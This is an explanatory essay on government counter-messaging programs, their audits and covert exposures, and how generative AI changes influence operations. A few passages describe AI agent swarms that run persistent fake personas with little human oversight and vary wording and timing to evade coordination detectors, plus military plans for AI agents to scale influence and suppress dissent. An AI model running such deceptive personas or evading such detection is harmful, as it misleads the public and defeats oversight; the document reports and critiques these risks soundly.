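# State counter-messaging programs and what they teach about responding to AI-scaled influence operations

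## What state counter-messaging is and what AI changes

State counter-messaging is a government's attempt, directly or through groups it pays, to rebut, undercut or displace an opponent's propaganda. In the 1980s, the US government's Active Measures Working Group exposed and answered Soviet disinformation. Programs aimed at violent extremists multiplied after the attacks of 11 September 2001, at first against al-Qaeda and later against Islamic State. Some offices, including the US State Department's Global Engagement Center, then began answering propaganda from foreign states too. Those states have since begun using AI to write and spread their material. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that, as this happened, the US government was cutting back its own efforts to debunk it.

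### Terms

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour that hides who is behind it or how it works. Some definitions leave out secrecy. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) covers only efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity, but the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, counted any effort that a state coordinates or supports to sway an audience in its own interest. The Atlantic Council's definition includes a ministry's open rebuttal of terrorist propaganda and excludes a secret campaign by a private firm for a private client. Requiring secrecy reverses both results, but it also means that a government that secretly pays bloggers to argue against extremists is running an influence operation. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* proposes judging any operation by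 the openness of its origins, the quality of its content and what it calls on people to do, and these criteria do not exempt the state's own campaigns.

Most later writing on counter-messaging borrows its vocabulary from *Review of Programs to Counter Narratives of Violent Extremism*, a 2013 study by Briggs and Feve for the Canadian government. It divides counter-messaging into three types. In government strategic communications, a government explains what it does and corrects misinformation. Counter-narratives directly challenge an extremist or hostile story, while alternative narratives offer a positive story without arguing against the hostile one.

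In a hypothetical influence operation, a foreign intelligence service opens forty social media accounts in the names of local mothers, who all report that a town's new water plant is making their children ill. The health ministry responds with the simplest form of counter-messaging, publishing the plant's test results under its own name. A charity makes a counter-narrative, a short film showing that the photographs of the sick children were taken at a hospital abroad six years before the plant opened. In an alternative narrative, families and engineers might describe the years when the town had no safe water and what changed when the plant came, without mentioning the rumour.

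*A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism or violent extremism* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) found published evaluations of 25 live campaigns. Twenty-one of them targeted Islamist or jihadist extremism alone, and most of those with a stated audience aimed at young people. Governments or the EU funded at least twelve, and the review found no clear information about who funded another eight. Applying these results to foreign political propaganda therefore means reasoning by analogy, because a teenager drawn to a violent group is in a quite different position from a voter who scrolls past a false story about a candidate.

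### The five links

Every persuasion campaign, hostile or friendly, depends on the same steps. Its makers produce and distribute content, and people must then notice it, believe it and change their behaviour. The psychologist William McGuire described a similar sequence. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning paper for an American health campaign, used his model to set modest expectations, because some of the audience drops out at each stage and a campaign therefore needs very high exposure for its effect on the population to be measurable.

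Few people may intend to act on a campaign's message, even when it is pleasant and nobody argues against it. In *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®*, Davies, Pescud and colleagues (2025) surveyed 661 adults in Western Australia after four weeks of advertising for the idea that the arts are good for mental health. About 24% knew the slogan. Of those, 49% understood it; 97% of the people who understood it agreed with it, and 72% of the people who agreed intended to act on it. Overall, about 8% of respondents intended to act, and the survey did not measure whether they did.

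The campaign cost AUD$198,965, of which 23% went on making the material and 77% on distributing it. If software had done all the creative work for free, the campaign would still have cost about AUD$153,000.

Generative AI mainly reduces the work of producing content. Operators use language models to write and translate. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a network of likely Chinese origin that had ChatGPT produce material in English, Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese. Models also supply personas, the fictional people that accounts pose as, and can keep them in character. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, pointed out in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, that older fake accounts often misused slang or copied their text, whereas newer ones can suit their language to a community and converse with its members.

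*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that coordinate across platforms with little human oversight and adjust to the reactions they get. One operator could run thousands of these personas around the clock, test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. Because the agents would vary their wording and posting times, they would also evade detectors that look for accounts behaving suspiciously alike. Much of this is forecast, and the paper says that whether swarms harm democracy depends on how platforms are designed and governed.

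One-to-one conversation with voters used to require human canvassers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested political conversations between a chatbot and members of the public. Computing cost about $0.05 per conversation, but recruiting participants through advertising on Meta's platforms raised the total to $3.68. A second advertisement, which offered a dollar for taking part, reached 8,253 users, of whom 73 typed more than one statement to the bot. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well argue better, but better arguments can't persuade people who never open the chat.

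A real audience and a trusted outlet are harder to create than text. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and Schroeder and colleagues report no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that persuasion was not the operation's only aim. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that foreign operations reach the most people when they get into channels the audience already trusts. Russian operators placed articles in independent news sites under a false name in 2016, recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and paid well-known American influencers in 2024.

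Brandt's own example shows that AI can also be the trusted channel. In October 2026 a fake video, which researchers tied to the Russia-linked group Storm-1516, accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it on X in a day. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to users who asked about it, because there was still little reliable reporting to draw on. Brandt doubts that the group set out to reach the chatbots, but it got distribution there without buying an advertisement or persuading an editor.

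Some operations can also work without being believed. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that Storm-1516 mostly tries to change what people talk about. They tracked 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his family. Each story had a keyword, such as "Cartier", that nobody had previously used alongside his name. In the week after a story appeared, posts with its keyword made up an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X. This count includes posts that mock or deny the story, so it measures attention, not belief. An operation may still succeed by drawing attention if politicians mistake that attention for public opinion.

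### Reach, backfire and credibility

State programs have run into the same three problems again and again, and each is difficult to measure for its own reason.

Reach is the number of people to whom a message was shown. Platforms readily supply that figure, along with engagement (likes, shares, comments and clicks). A program also needs to know how many of those people belonged to its intended audience, but this is hard to measure because sympathisers with a violent group are few and do not identify themselves. Eight of the 25 campaigns that Treacy and colleagues reviewed had no stated target audience, so an evaluator has nothing to compare the view count with.

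A message backfires when it moves its audience away from the intended belief or behaviour. One cause is reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to decide. Briggs and Feve warned that trying to win the argument can be counter-productive with people who think in black and white, and that a government which keeps answering extremists' accusations lets them set the agenda. Detecting backfire requires a comparison group and a sample with enough of the people the message is meant to influence. If one resident in a hundred sympathises with a violent group, a survey of 1,000 residents will contain about ten sympathisers. A film could harden the views of all ten while the town's average improved.

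Credibility is the audience's willingness to trust the messenger. Ferguson (2016), in *Countering violent extremism through media and communication strategies*, concluded that it is crucial, and Briggs and Feve thought that governments often lack it with the people they most want to reach. They also described a "say-do gap", where a government's conduct contradicts its message. A common remedy is to have someone else deliver the message. But if the audience does not know who is paying, an evaluation measures trust in the apparent speaker, and the result may not hold once a journalist names the sponsor.

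All three reflect a shortage of evidence about what people did. In *Do CVE counter-messaging campaigns work?*, a review of work on countering violent extremism (CVE), Reed, Glazzard and Treacy noted that none of the evaluations they reviewed had measured a change in behaviour, and that most campaigns relied on social media metrics, which largely cannot show one. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets the strictest standard. It defines influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign, and treats everything else as an intermediate variable. Hostile operations are no easier to assess. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) observed that AI can increase their quantity and quality, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

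### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who uncover an influence operation can rarely run an experiment on it, so they need another way to judge whether it matters. *The Breakout Scale*, Ben Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, proposes one based on what an outsider can observe: how many platforms and communities the material has reached, and who has repeated it. The water-plant rumour could reach every level of the scale.

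- Category One: the material stays in one community on one platform. The invented mothers post in a single Facebook group for local parents, and it goes no further.
- Category Two: it spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform. Parents' groups on Telegram and TikTok pick it up too.
- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms. Anti-government activists and alternative-health pages are now sharing it as well.
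- Category Four: it leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets amplify it. A regional newspaper runs the mothers' story.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it. A candidate for mayor brings it up in a speech.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. The council shuts the plant.

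On this wording, a call for violence puts an operation in Category Six even if hardly anyone has read it, so the top category covers both the effects an operation has had and the danger it poses. OpenAI uses the scale for operations it finds on its own services and rates most of them One or Two, though in October 2026 it gave a Russian campaign a Five and an Iranian one a Four, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). CyberScoop interpreted the high ratings as a sign that the stories were big enough to draw fact checks and official denials. A government's rebuttal can therefore be part of the evidence that an operation has broken out.

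Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale lets analysts gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. This makes it quick to apply, but a rating of Four doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral, and could give a low rating to fake personas that spend months befriending members of one small group, which is work that AI makes cheaper.

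### The responses and two tests

Governments, platforms and AI companies have eight main responses available.

- Overt rebuttal: a government answers the hostile story under its own name.
- Funded third-party voices: a government pays or trains others, such as former extremists or charities, to speak, with or without disclosing its role.
- Prebunking: someone warns people about a manipulation technique or false claim before they meet it.
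- Attribution: a government, company or researcher publicly names who is behind an operation.
- Takedown: a platform or AI company removes the accounts an operation uses.
- Labels and provenance: a notice tells viewers that a post is, say, AI-made, or a verifiable record shows where a piece of media came from and how it was edited.
- AI-delivered correction: a chatbot talks a person through the evidence against a false claim.
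- Legal restriction: the state bans or limits certain content, accounts or tools by law.

Two tests apply to all of them. The first is whether the response changes what people see or believe. It includes what people see because a takedown can work by keeping a story from reaching more readers, even if it changes no one's mind. This standard is looser than SKEMA Publika's, which would count only changes in behaviour and leave almost nothing in the present record to compare.

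The other test is how much power the response gives the state over lawful speech. Publishing water tests gives it none. An order to remove the forty invented mothers gives it some, and an order to remove every post that blames the plant for illness gives it much more, because that order would also silence a real mother with a sick child. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want defences to look for false identity and coordination, so that nobody has to decide what is true. They concede that a government could still use such rules as a political weapon by enforcing them selectively against platforms it disliked. A state can also act without any rule by informally pressuring private companies to restrict speech, which is called jawboning.

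## Audits of overt programs and exposures of covert ones

Much of what the public knows about state counter-messaging comes from auditors and from investigators outside government. Auditors can demand files and interview staff, so they can establish what a program spent, who ran it and whether it followed its own rules. Journalists and researchers work from leaks, former officials and the accounts that platforms take down, and can establish that a government hid its role. Hardly any of these auditors and investigators studied the audience, so their findings rarely show whether a program reached the people who mattered or changed their minds.

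### "Think Again Turn Away" and the ISIS Land video

The first American efforts after September 2001 offered alternative narratives. In 2002 Charlotte Beers, a former advertising executive who ran the State Department's public diplomacy, spent $15 million on "Shared Values", a set of videos about Muslims living contentedly in the United States. According to *In a propaganda war against Islamic State* (Anchorage Daily News, 2015), some in the department called it the "Happy Muslim" campaign, and officials quickly shelved it. Karen Hughes, who took over public diplomacy in 2005, set up a Digital Outreach Team to defend US policy in hostile chat rooms.

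The government then created four dedicated centers in ten years, each replacing the last: the Counterterrorism Communication Center in 2006, the Global Strategic Engagement Center in 2008, the Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications (CSCC) in 2010 and the Global Engagement Center in 2016. Sources disagree about when the CSCC began. President Obama backed the idea at a White House meeting in July 2010 but signed the order establishing the center only in September 2011, the start date given in *Strategic Communications* (McFadden, 2017), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis.

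Obama's order required the CIA, the Pentagon and the Justice Department to lend the CSCC staff and resources. The center's first director, Richard LeBaron, thought that campaigns like "Shared Values" had mainly convinced Muslims that the United States saw them as a problem. He wanted to address only the tiny fraction of Muslims to whom al-Qaeda appealed. Alberto Fernandez, an Arabic-speaking diplomat who replaced him in early 2012, ran the center more like the attack team of an election campaign. His annual budget was $5 million to $6 million, while the Pentagon spent about $150 million a year on influencing public opinion. His online team worked five days a week and was rarely on duty when Middle Eastern internet use peaked.

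At first the center published nothing in English, partly because rules barred the State Department from trying to influence Americans. When gunmen from the Somali group al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi shopping mall in September 2013, the group's supporters celebrated on Twitter in English, and the American team could answer only in Somali or Arabic. Later that year, with Islamic State recruiting in English, the center dropped the language restriction and launched "Think Again Turn Away", a campaign on Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and other sites.

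Much of the campaign consisted of arguing with extremists. One post showed a feeble-looking Osama bin Laden watching television, as a reminder to Islamic State's followers of what happens to terrorists who target Americans. In a 2015 critique, MERIP, a publisher of research and commentary on the Middle East, collected examples of how such posts could go wrong. When asked about drone strikes and American support for Israel, the account replied that jihadist recruiters were liars. It passed on a debunked report that Islamic State had ordered female circumcision. It also quoted Saudi clerics, whom jihadists despise, as evidence that the group was un-Islamic. A hostile critic chose these examples, and they show the quality of the posts rather than their effect. The reply about drone strikes and Israel does illustrate the "say-do gap" that Briggs and Feve described, since the account answered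 a complaint about American conduct by changing the subject.

In July 2014 the center posted "Welcome to ISIS Land", a video about a minute long that used Islamic State's own footage of its killings and invited recruits to learn skills such as "crucifying and executing Muslims". Only the closing frame identified the State Department as its maker. Few people noticed it among the center's nearly 300 other clips until a Guardian reporter linked to it, CNN ran a segment and the comedian John Oliver mocked it. The video then passed 844,000 views on YouTube.

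The effect of those views is hard to judge. Many of the viewers presumably came from the news coverage, and nobody could show that any of them had been at risk of joining Islamic State. Rita Katz, whose company SITE tracks terrorist groups online, argued that the campaign helped the enemy by advertising its cruelty and widening its audience. A State Department spokeswoman, Marie Harf, objected to graphic images going out under the department's seal. Fernandez had cleared the video in advance with the White House, the CIA, the Pentagon and his own department.

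The center cited Islamic State's reaction as evidence of success. The group had set up a Twitter account to argue with the American team, flooded the platforms with complaints to get the team's accounts suspended, and made death threats, one of which led to an arrest in Spain. This shows that the group had noticed the center, but not that potential recruits had noticed it or sided with the Americans.

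Edward Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked how anyone could call the work effective without measuring its impact. Fernandez thought this standard was impossible to meet. "How do you prove a negative?" he asked, adding that no would-be terrorist would ever come forward and credit a video. He was right that nobody can count the people who stayed at home because of a video, but a center can compare people it reached with similar people it did not, which doesn't require anyone to come forward.

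Recruitment totals also don't show whether the messaging worked. McFadden cited an estimate that Islamic State had enrolled over 6,000 new members in June 2014 as a sign that the department's efforts were falling short. The group captured Mosul and declared a caliphate that month, so recruitment could have surged even if a messaging office with a $5 million budget was doing useful work.

### The expert review of 2015

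The department replaced Fernandez early in 2015 with Rashad Hussain, a former White House adviser, and told the unit to stop taunting Islamic State. Hussain wanted material that was "more factual and testimonial", based on defectors' accounts and the group's battlefield losses. The White House then asked six outsiders, including veterans of Google and Twitter, to review the whole effort. They spent three weeks on it and delivered about 100 pages of slides.

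Officials would not release the slides, so The Washington Post's *Panel casts doubt on U.S. propaganda efforts against ISIS* (2015) reports the findings from people who had seen or been briefed on them. One official said the panel seriously questioned whether Washington should send such messages under its own name. Its members doubted American credibility with Muslim audiences and saw little evidence that the program had reduced the flow of recruits. They expected third parties to do more damage to Islamic State's brand than the US government could. They liked the defector campaign and the plan for messaging centers run with allies, the first of which had opened in the United Arab Emirates.

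Some State Department staff questioned the panel's credentials. None of its members spoke Arabic, had expertise on terrorist groups or held a clearance to see classified work, and the review took only three weeks. Richard Stengel, the under secretary in charge, said that the operation was "trending upward" and had already moved toward factual content and foreign partners. The review is best read as the opinion of people who knew marketing but had no new data on what Muslim audiences believed. They would probably have found "scant evidence" of an effect even if there had been one, because the program had never been set up to detect it.

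### The Global Engagement Center under audit

In March 2016 Obama replaced the CSCC with the Global Engagement Center, which was to work more through partners. That December, Congress expanded the center's mission beyond terrorist propaganda to include disinformation from foreign states, and set its authority to expire after eight years. In fiscal year 2018 the center received about $98.7 million, more than fifteen times what Fernandez had. That total included $20 million from the Pentagon.

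Much of this money went out as grants and cooperative agreements, in which the government takes a larger part in the work. The State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its independent watchdog, examined these awards in *Audit of Global Engagement Center Federal Assistance Award Management and Monitoring* (2020). The center had made 39 awards worth $58.6 million in fiscal 2018. Auditors read the stated purpose of each one and found that 38 fit the center's legal mandate. They then tested ten, worth about $34.6 million, in detail.

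The results were poor. Three of the ten risk assessments contained errors, including one that placed a project planned for Kenya in Nigeria. Documents for all ten awards named the same official as the government's representative, but he told the auditors that he handled only paperwork and took no part in running or reviewing the projects. Nine of the ten monitoring and evaluation plans lacked required elements. For four of the ten awards, the recipients' performance reports described the quarter's activities without tying them to any indicator.

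The monitoring plans matter more than the misplaced country for judging whether counter-messaging works. Department rules call for a baseline, usually taken before or at the start of a project, and targets to measure change against. If a project never takes a baseline, nobody can reconstruct one later. The auditors blamed a shortage of experienced staff. The center agreed to all five recommendations and hired more people.

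The inspectors returned in late 2021 for a broader review, published as State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022). The center then had 167 staff, 117 of them contractors, and its fiscal 2020 budget had been $74.26 million. All 43 people in its analytics and research division were contractors, and some staff worried that contractors were deciding to publish reports without a government employee's approval. The center had lacked a presidentially appointed head for nearly half its existence.

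Congress had told the center to lead the government's work against foreign propaganda, but the inspectors found that it only supported the work of others. This was partly beyond its control. The Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had started their own programs, and some agencies with competing mandates had far more money. Inside the State Department, the bureau responsible for the Middle East refused to approve some of the center's programs, including one to answer Iranian propaganda in Syria. Many officials in the field also still associated the center with the CSCC, which had a bad reputation.

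The center planned and evaluated its work poorly. Its leaders revised its strategy in 2019 but did not explain the new priorities to staff, who found the document too complex to use. The leaders also wrote no plan for carrying it out. The center did not conduct the program evaluations that the department requires every year. Most of the evaluations it did do concerned counterterrorism, the subject of only two of its ten strategic objectives, so its much larger effort against Russia, China and Iran went largely unexamined. The contractors who coordinated evaluations could not make decisions and had to wait for a front office that was slow to reply. The inspectors judged that leaders could not accurately tell whether the center was meeting its goals.

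The center accepted all 18 of the inspectors' recommendations. The inspectors also credited a 2020 report on Russia's propaganda network with helping foreign governments, journalists and researchers resist it, and said the center's relations with other agencies had improved. This is evidence that professionals found the center useful, but the inspection contains no evidence on whether the center led anyone in Serbia or Slovakia to doubt a Russian story.

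### Closure in 2024 and 2025

The center's authority lapsed on 23 December 2024. Matthew Weed's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes several attempts to save it, including a proposal to extend it through fiscal 2031 provided none of its money went to groups engaged in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship. Congress passed none of them. Opponents charged that organizations the center funded had helped restrict Americans' speech, and disputed its effectiveness. The auditors and inspectors had recommended fixing the center rather than closing it.

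The department moved the staff to a new office, Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025, less than four months later. Rubio's *To Protect Free Speech the Censorship Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled* (2025) treated the new office as the old one under another name and declared, "Whatever name it goes by, GEC is dead." His statement accused it of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans but gave no details of how, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, replied that the administration was leaving the global information space to Moscow and Beijing. The Daily Signal quoted Rubio as saying that whatever the department now spent would go toward "pro-American messaging"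 and protecting free speech.

### The European Union's auditors

The European Union's work was more modest in tone, and its auditors found a similar gap. Since 2015, the EU's diplomatic service has had a team responding to Russian disinformation. The team is best known for EUvsDisinfo, a public website and database of false stories. In December 2018 the EU adopted an action plan that added a Rapid Alert System for member states to warn each other and coordinate their responses.

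The European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) judged the plan relevant when it was drawn up but incomplete, and criticised the lack of proper arrangements for coordination and accountability. The Rapid Alert System had brought member states together, but at the time of the audit it had issued no alerts and governments had not used it to attribute operations jointly, which was one of its intended uses. The auditors credited EUvsDisinfo with raising awareness of Russian disinformation, but asked whether a site run by a diplomatic service could be seen as independent, since readers might take it for the EU's official position. This is a milder form of the American credibility problem, because the EU's name on the site affects how people read it.

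### Covert work and how it came to light

Auditors mostly review programs that a government admits to running. The Iran Disinformation Project, one of the Global Engagement Center's 39 awards, fell between overt and covert because the State Department paid for it but an outside organization delivered the messages. Auditors found that the award's purpose did not match the center's mandate, because officials had mixed up two proposals from the same applicant. The paperwork combined the title, purpose and $1.4 million budget of a plan to encourage civic organizing in Iran with the objectives of a $500,000 plan to rebut Iranian propaganda. The recipient pointed out the mistake within a month, but nobody corrected it.

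In 2019 a congressional staff member told the center that the project's Twitter account had been criticising human rights workers, academics and journalists, some of them US citizens. The center suspended the award on 31 May, saying the activity fell outside the agreed work, and then terminated it. Officials maintained that the recipient had otherwise pursued the center's proper objectives. The auditors did not assess whether the tweets broke the agreement, so their account establishes how the government supervised the money but leaves open whether anyone in government wanted the attacks.

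State Department OIG's *Internal Controls Are Needed To Safeguard Inherently Governmental Functions* (2022) covered five of the center's agreements related to Iran. On four of them, contractors could approve recipients' work plans, a decision that federal policy reserves for government employees. In two cases, a contractor had told recipients what to say about sensitive Iranian topics. The official overseeing the awards, who was not copied on the exchanges, said the resulting messages contradicted the department's own guidance. The government could therefore be paying partners for messages it would not have approved.

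The Pentagon's covert work raised sharper questions about secrecy. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed networks of fake accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied them in *Unheard Voice* (2022). The accounts posed as independent news outlets and ordinary people, some with computer-generated faces, and criticised Russia, China and Iran. The Twitter data contained 146 accounts and nearly 300,000 tweets. Most posts got a handful of likes or retweets at most, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data declared a link to the US military.

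That last finding counts against the argument that a government must hide its name to be heard. It isn't a fair test, though, because the open accounts may have been older or better funded, and follower counts don't show who the followers were or what they thought. Researchers also saw only the accounts that the platforms had caught, and a successful network might still be running. The platforms named the United States as the presumed country of origin, and Twitter also named Britain. Meta later linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military. That September, the journalist Ellen Nakashima reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its clandestine messaging. A spokesman said that such operations supported national security and had to comply with law and policy.

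Two years later, the Reuters reporters Chris Bing and Joel Schectman described a worse case in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). From the spring of 2020 until mid-2021, the US military used fake accounts to disparage Chinese aid in the Philippines, especially the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions by former officials. Many posts used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where accounts played on the fear that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were forbidden to Muslims.

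Several American diplomats in the region had objected, but a 2019 order by the defense secretary let commanders proceed without the State Department's agreement. This is a harm of secrecy, because the officials best placed to see the danger had no veto and the public could not weigh in. A Pentagon spokeswoman defended the use of social media to counter "malign influence" aimed at the United States and its allies, and pointed out that China had falsely blamed the United States for the pandemic. The Defense Department later acknowledged, in a letter to the Philippine government also reported by Reuters, that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and made missteps.

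It is much harder to say how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of those accounts. By June 2021 the country had fully vaccinated only 2.1 million of its 114 million people, but vaccines were scarce, and a scandal over a dengue vaccine a few years earlier had already damaged public trust. Reuters had the accounts and the Pentagon's admission, but no survey comparing people who saw the accounts with similar people who did not. The case against the campaign does not depend on such a number, because it was dangerous for a government to secretly discourage people from taking a vaccine in a pandemic, even if few of them listened.

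Britain's covert sponsorship was gentler and aimed at its own citizens. The Home Office set up the Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) in 2007 to shape its counter-terrorism messaging. In May 2016 Ian Cobain and colleagues reported in the Guardian that the unit had been paying a private company, Breakthrough Media, to produce films, websites, leaflets and social media pages for campaigns that looked like the independent work of Muslim community groups. One of them, Help for Syria, advised people on how to support Syrians without travelling there. Its organisers talked to students at university events and delivered leaflets to 760,000 homes, and the recipients did not know the government was behind the campaign.

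The Home Office replied that the work involved sensitive issues and vulnerable communities, and that it had needed to build relationships away from the media. It said it was right to support and protect people who spoke out against extremism, and that partner organisations could decide whether to discuss the relationship publicly. This deserves some weight, because a young Muslim who publicly takes government money to criticise jihadists may face threats. But protecting speakers this way means the audience doesn't know whose message it is hearing. Critics argued that exposure would make Muslims suspicious even of groups that had never worked with the Home Office. The reporting cannot establish how often exposure had this effect, and the leaflet count cannot show how many young people stayed away from Syria.

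### American plans for AI-generated messaging

Covert campaigns by people were slow and often clumsy. In 2025 the US Special Operations Command, which runs much of the military's psychological warfare, included AI agents in a list of technologies it wants to buy within five to seven years. According to Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, it wants a contractor to supply agents "with specialized roles to increase the scale of influence operations" overseas. The command's document states that the online world moves too fast for military personnel to engage audiences adequately, and it describes controlling narratives in real time and suppressing "dissenting arguments".

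A spokesman, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that people would oversee any such system and make the decisions, under the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI, and that the operations do not target Americans. Law and Pentagon policy generally forbid targeting Americans, but a post written for a foreign audience can easily reach them. The shopping list proves intent, but it doesn't prove that the system exists. Such a system might also solve the wrong problem, because the *Unheard Voice* accounts posted hundreds of thousands of times and still found few readers.

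*Channeling Augustus*, by Erol Yayboke of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes starting with the audience instead. AI agents would first map which sites and accounts matter in a target country, with people checking the list, and then watch those sources for the right moment and group to address. Agents could also write the messages. Yayboke would forbid using the tools inside the United States, rule out content that encourages or excuses harm to civilians, and require human control at several points. He says the United States "does not have to play fair" with foreign targets, and he does not call for the messages to name their sponsor. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he has a professional stake in AI tools of this kind.

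In late March 2026 Rubio, who had closed the State Department's counter-propaganda office a year earlier, sent a cable telling embassies to take up the work themselves. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'* (Satter, 2026) reports that he told them to use X and work with military psychological operations units. He also told them to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders to carry the message, and to use unspecified AI tools.

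The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank that supports the idea, noted that psychological operations staff have worked with embassies for decades, including in Colombia. It argued that embassies are well placed to monitor the local information environment and have the relationships to respond to it. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, was more doubtful. He argued that the military's goals differ from those of diplomats, who need lasting goodwill, and that individual embassies would now face well-funded state campaigns without help from a central office. The cable recommends X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts. Uren pointed out that these notes check individual facts but do not expose the campaign behind the posts, and that a coordinated group can keep a note from appearing by making users look divided over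 it.

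## What reach and engagement figures show

Inspectors could establish how a messaging office spent its money, but claims that a campaign worked have mostly come from the people who ran it, and have relied on reach and engagement figures from the platforms. Treacy and colleagues reviewed 30 reports evaluating 25 live campaigns. They rated 21 of the reports low in quality, eight moderate and one high, and none of the reports measured behaviour.

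### How the reviewers searched and rated

The reviewers included only campaigns that had actually run, not messages written only for an experiment. They also excluded one-to-one conversations, work against hate speech in general and anything without an identifiable methods section. They searched nine databases in October 2019 and again in May 2023, followed up references, and searched the websites of 62 organisations, including governments, think tanks and social media companies. Two people screened each paper independently. The search covered only English, and governments can withhold unflattering evaluations, so the 30 reports may well make the field look better than it is.

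The reviewers rated each report on how relevant, reliable, valid and widely applicable its research was, and averaged the four ratings. Averaging lets a good mark in one area make up for a bad one in another, so the method was not especially harsh. The low marks came from ordinary problems. In 14 reports, the conclusions went beyond the results or did not fit them. Sixteen of the 25 campaigns reported no theory or guideline behind their design. Two claimed to have a theory of change, an account of how the activities should lead to the result, but only one set it out. Without such an account, a campaign can collect many numbers and not know which of them matter.

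Only three studies directly measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Two found no significant difference, and the third found some attitudes better and others worse. The only high rating went to Rezarta Bilali's field experiment with a radio drama in Burkina Faso. Listeners were slightly less ready to justify violence than a comparison group (1.42 against 1.47 on the survey's scale), and more of them intended to work with the police (63% against 58%). The two groups did not differ in their attitudes to extremism itself.

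Treacy and colleagues still saw some merit in counter-messaging as part of a broader effort. The UK Home Office, which had run its own covert campaigns, helped fund their research. The department would presumably have preferred higher ratings, which is a reason to take the low ones seriously.

### The Digital Outreach Team

The State Department's Digital Outreach Team began work in November 2006, and official figures exist for both its early and later years. According to the department's fact sheet *Digital Outreach Team* (2009), ten people were posting several dozen comments a week in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, and openly identified their employer. They avoided extremist sites, which had little traffic and whose users did not want to talk to Americans. Under the heading "Impact", the department listed press coverage, more than 2,000 messages and several hundred thousand "hits".

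Six years later the numbers were far bigger. The team reported 16.8 million Facebook impressions for 2015 in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Outreach Team* (2015), slides from April of that year, along with 1.06 million "engaged users" and 221,913 likes. It also reported 7.7 million impressions and 13,547 followers on Twitter.

An impression is one appearance of a post in front of one person, so somebody who sees twenty posts counts twenty times. The slides also give a Facebook reach of 9.8 million, defined as followers plus the followers' own followers. That would be the number of people who might have seen something, which can be much larger than the number who did. Most appearances led to nothing that Facebook could record, and the number of engaged users was 6.3% of the number of impressions.

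The slides give a higher engagement rate, 8.6%, although they define the rate as engagements divided by impressions. Part of the gap may arise because one person can like, share and comment, producing three engagements. But 8.6% is also exactly the unweighted average of the rates for the team's Arabic (8.2%), Urdu (8.9%) and Somali (8.7%) pages. If the team calculated it that way, the Somali page, with 1% of the impressions, counted as much as the Arabic page, with 89%.

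Even a correct rate would be weak evidence of persuasion. One Arabic banner drew more than 9,346 likes and 1,544 shares. Its speaker keeps quiet while Islamic State kills his Shia, Turkmen and Christian neighbours, and is alone when the killers come for him. Many of the people who liked it may have been Iraqis who already hated the group. If one engaged user in a thousand had been tempted to join, that would be about 1,060 people, but the figures would not identify them or show whether they came away less tempted. The slides include neither a baseline nor a comparison group.

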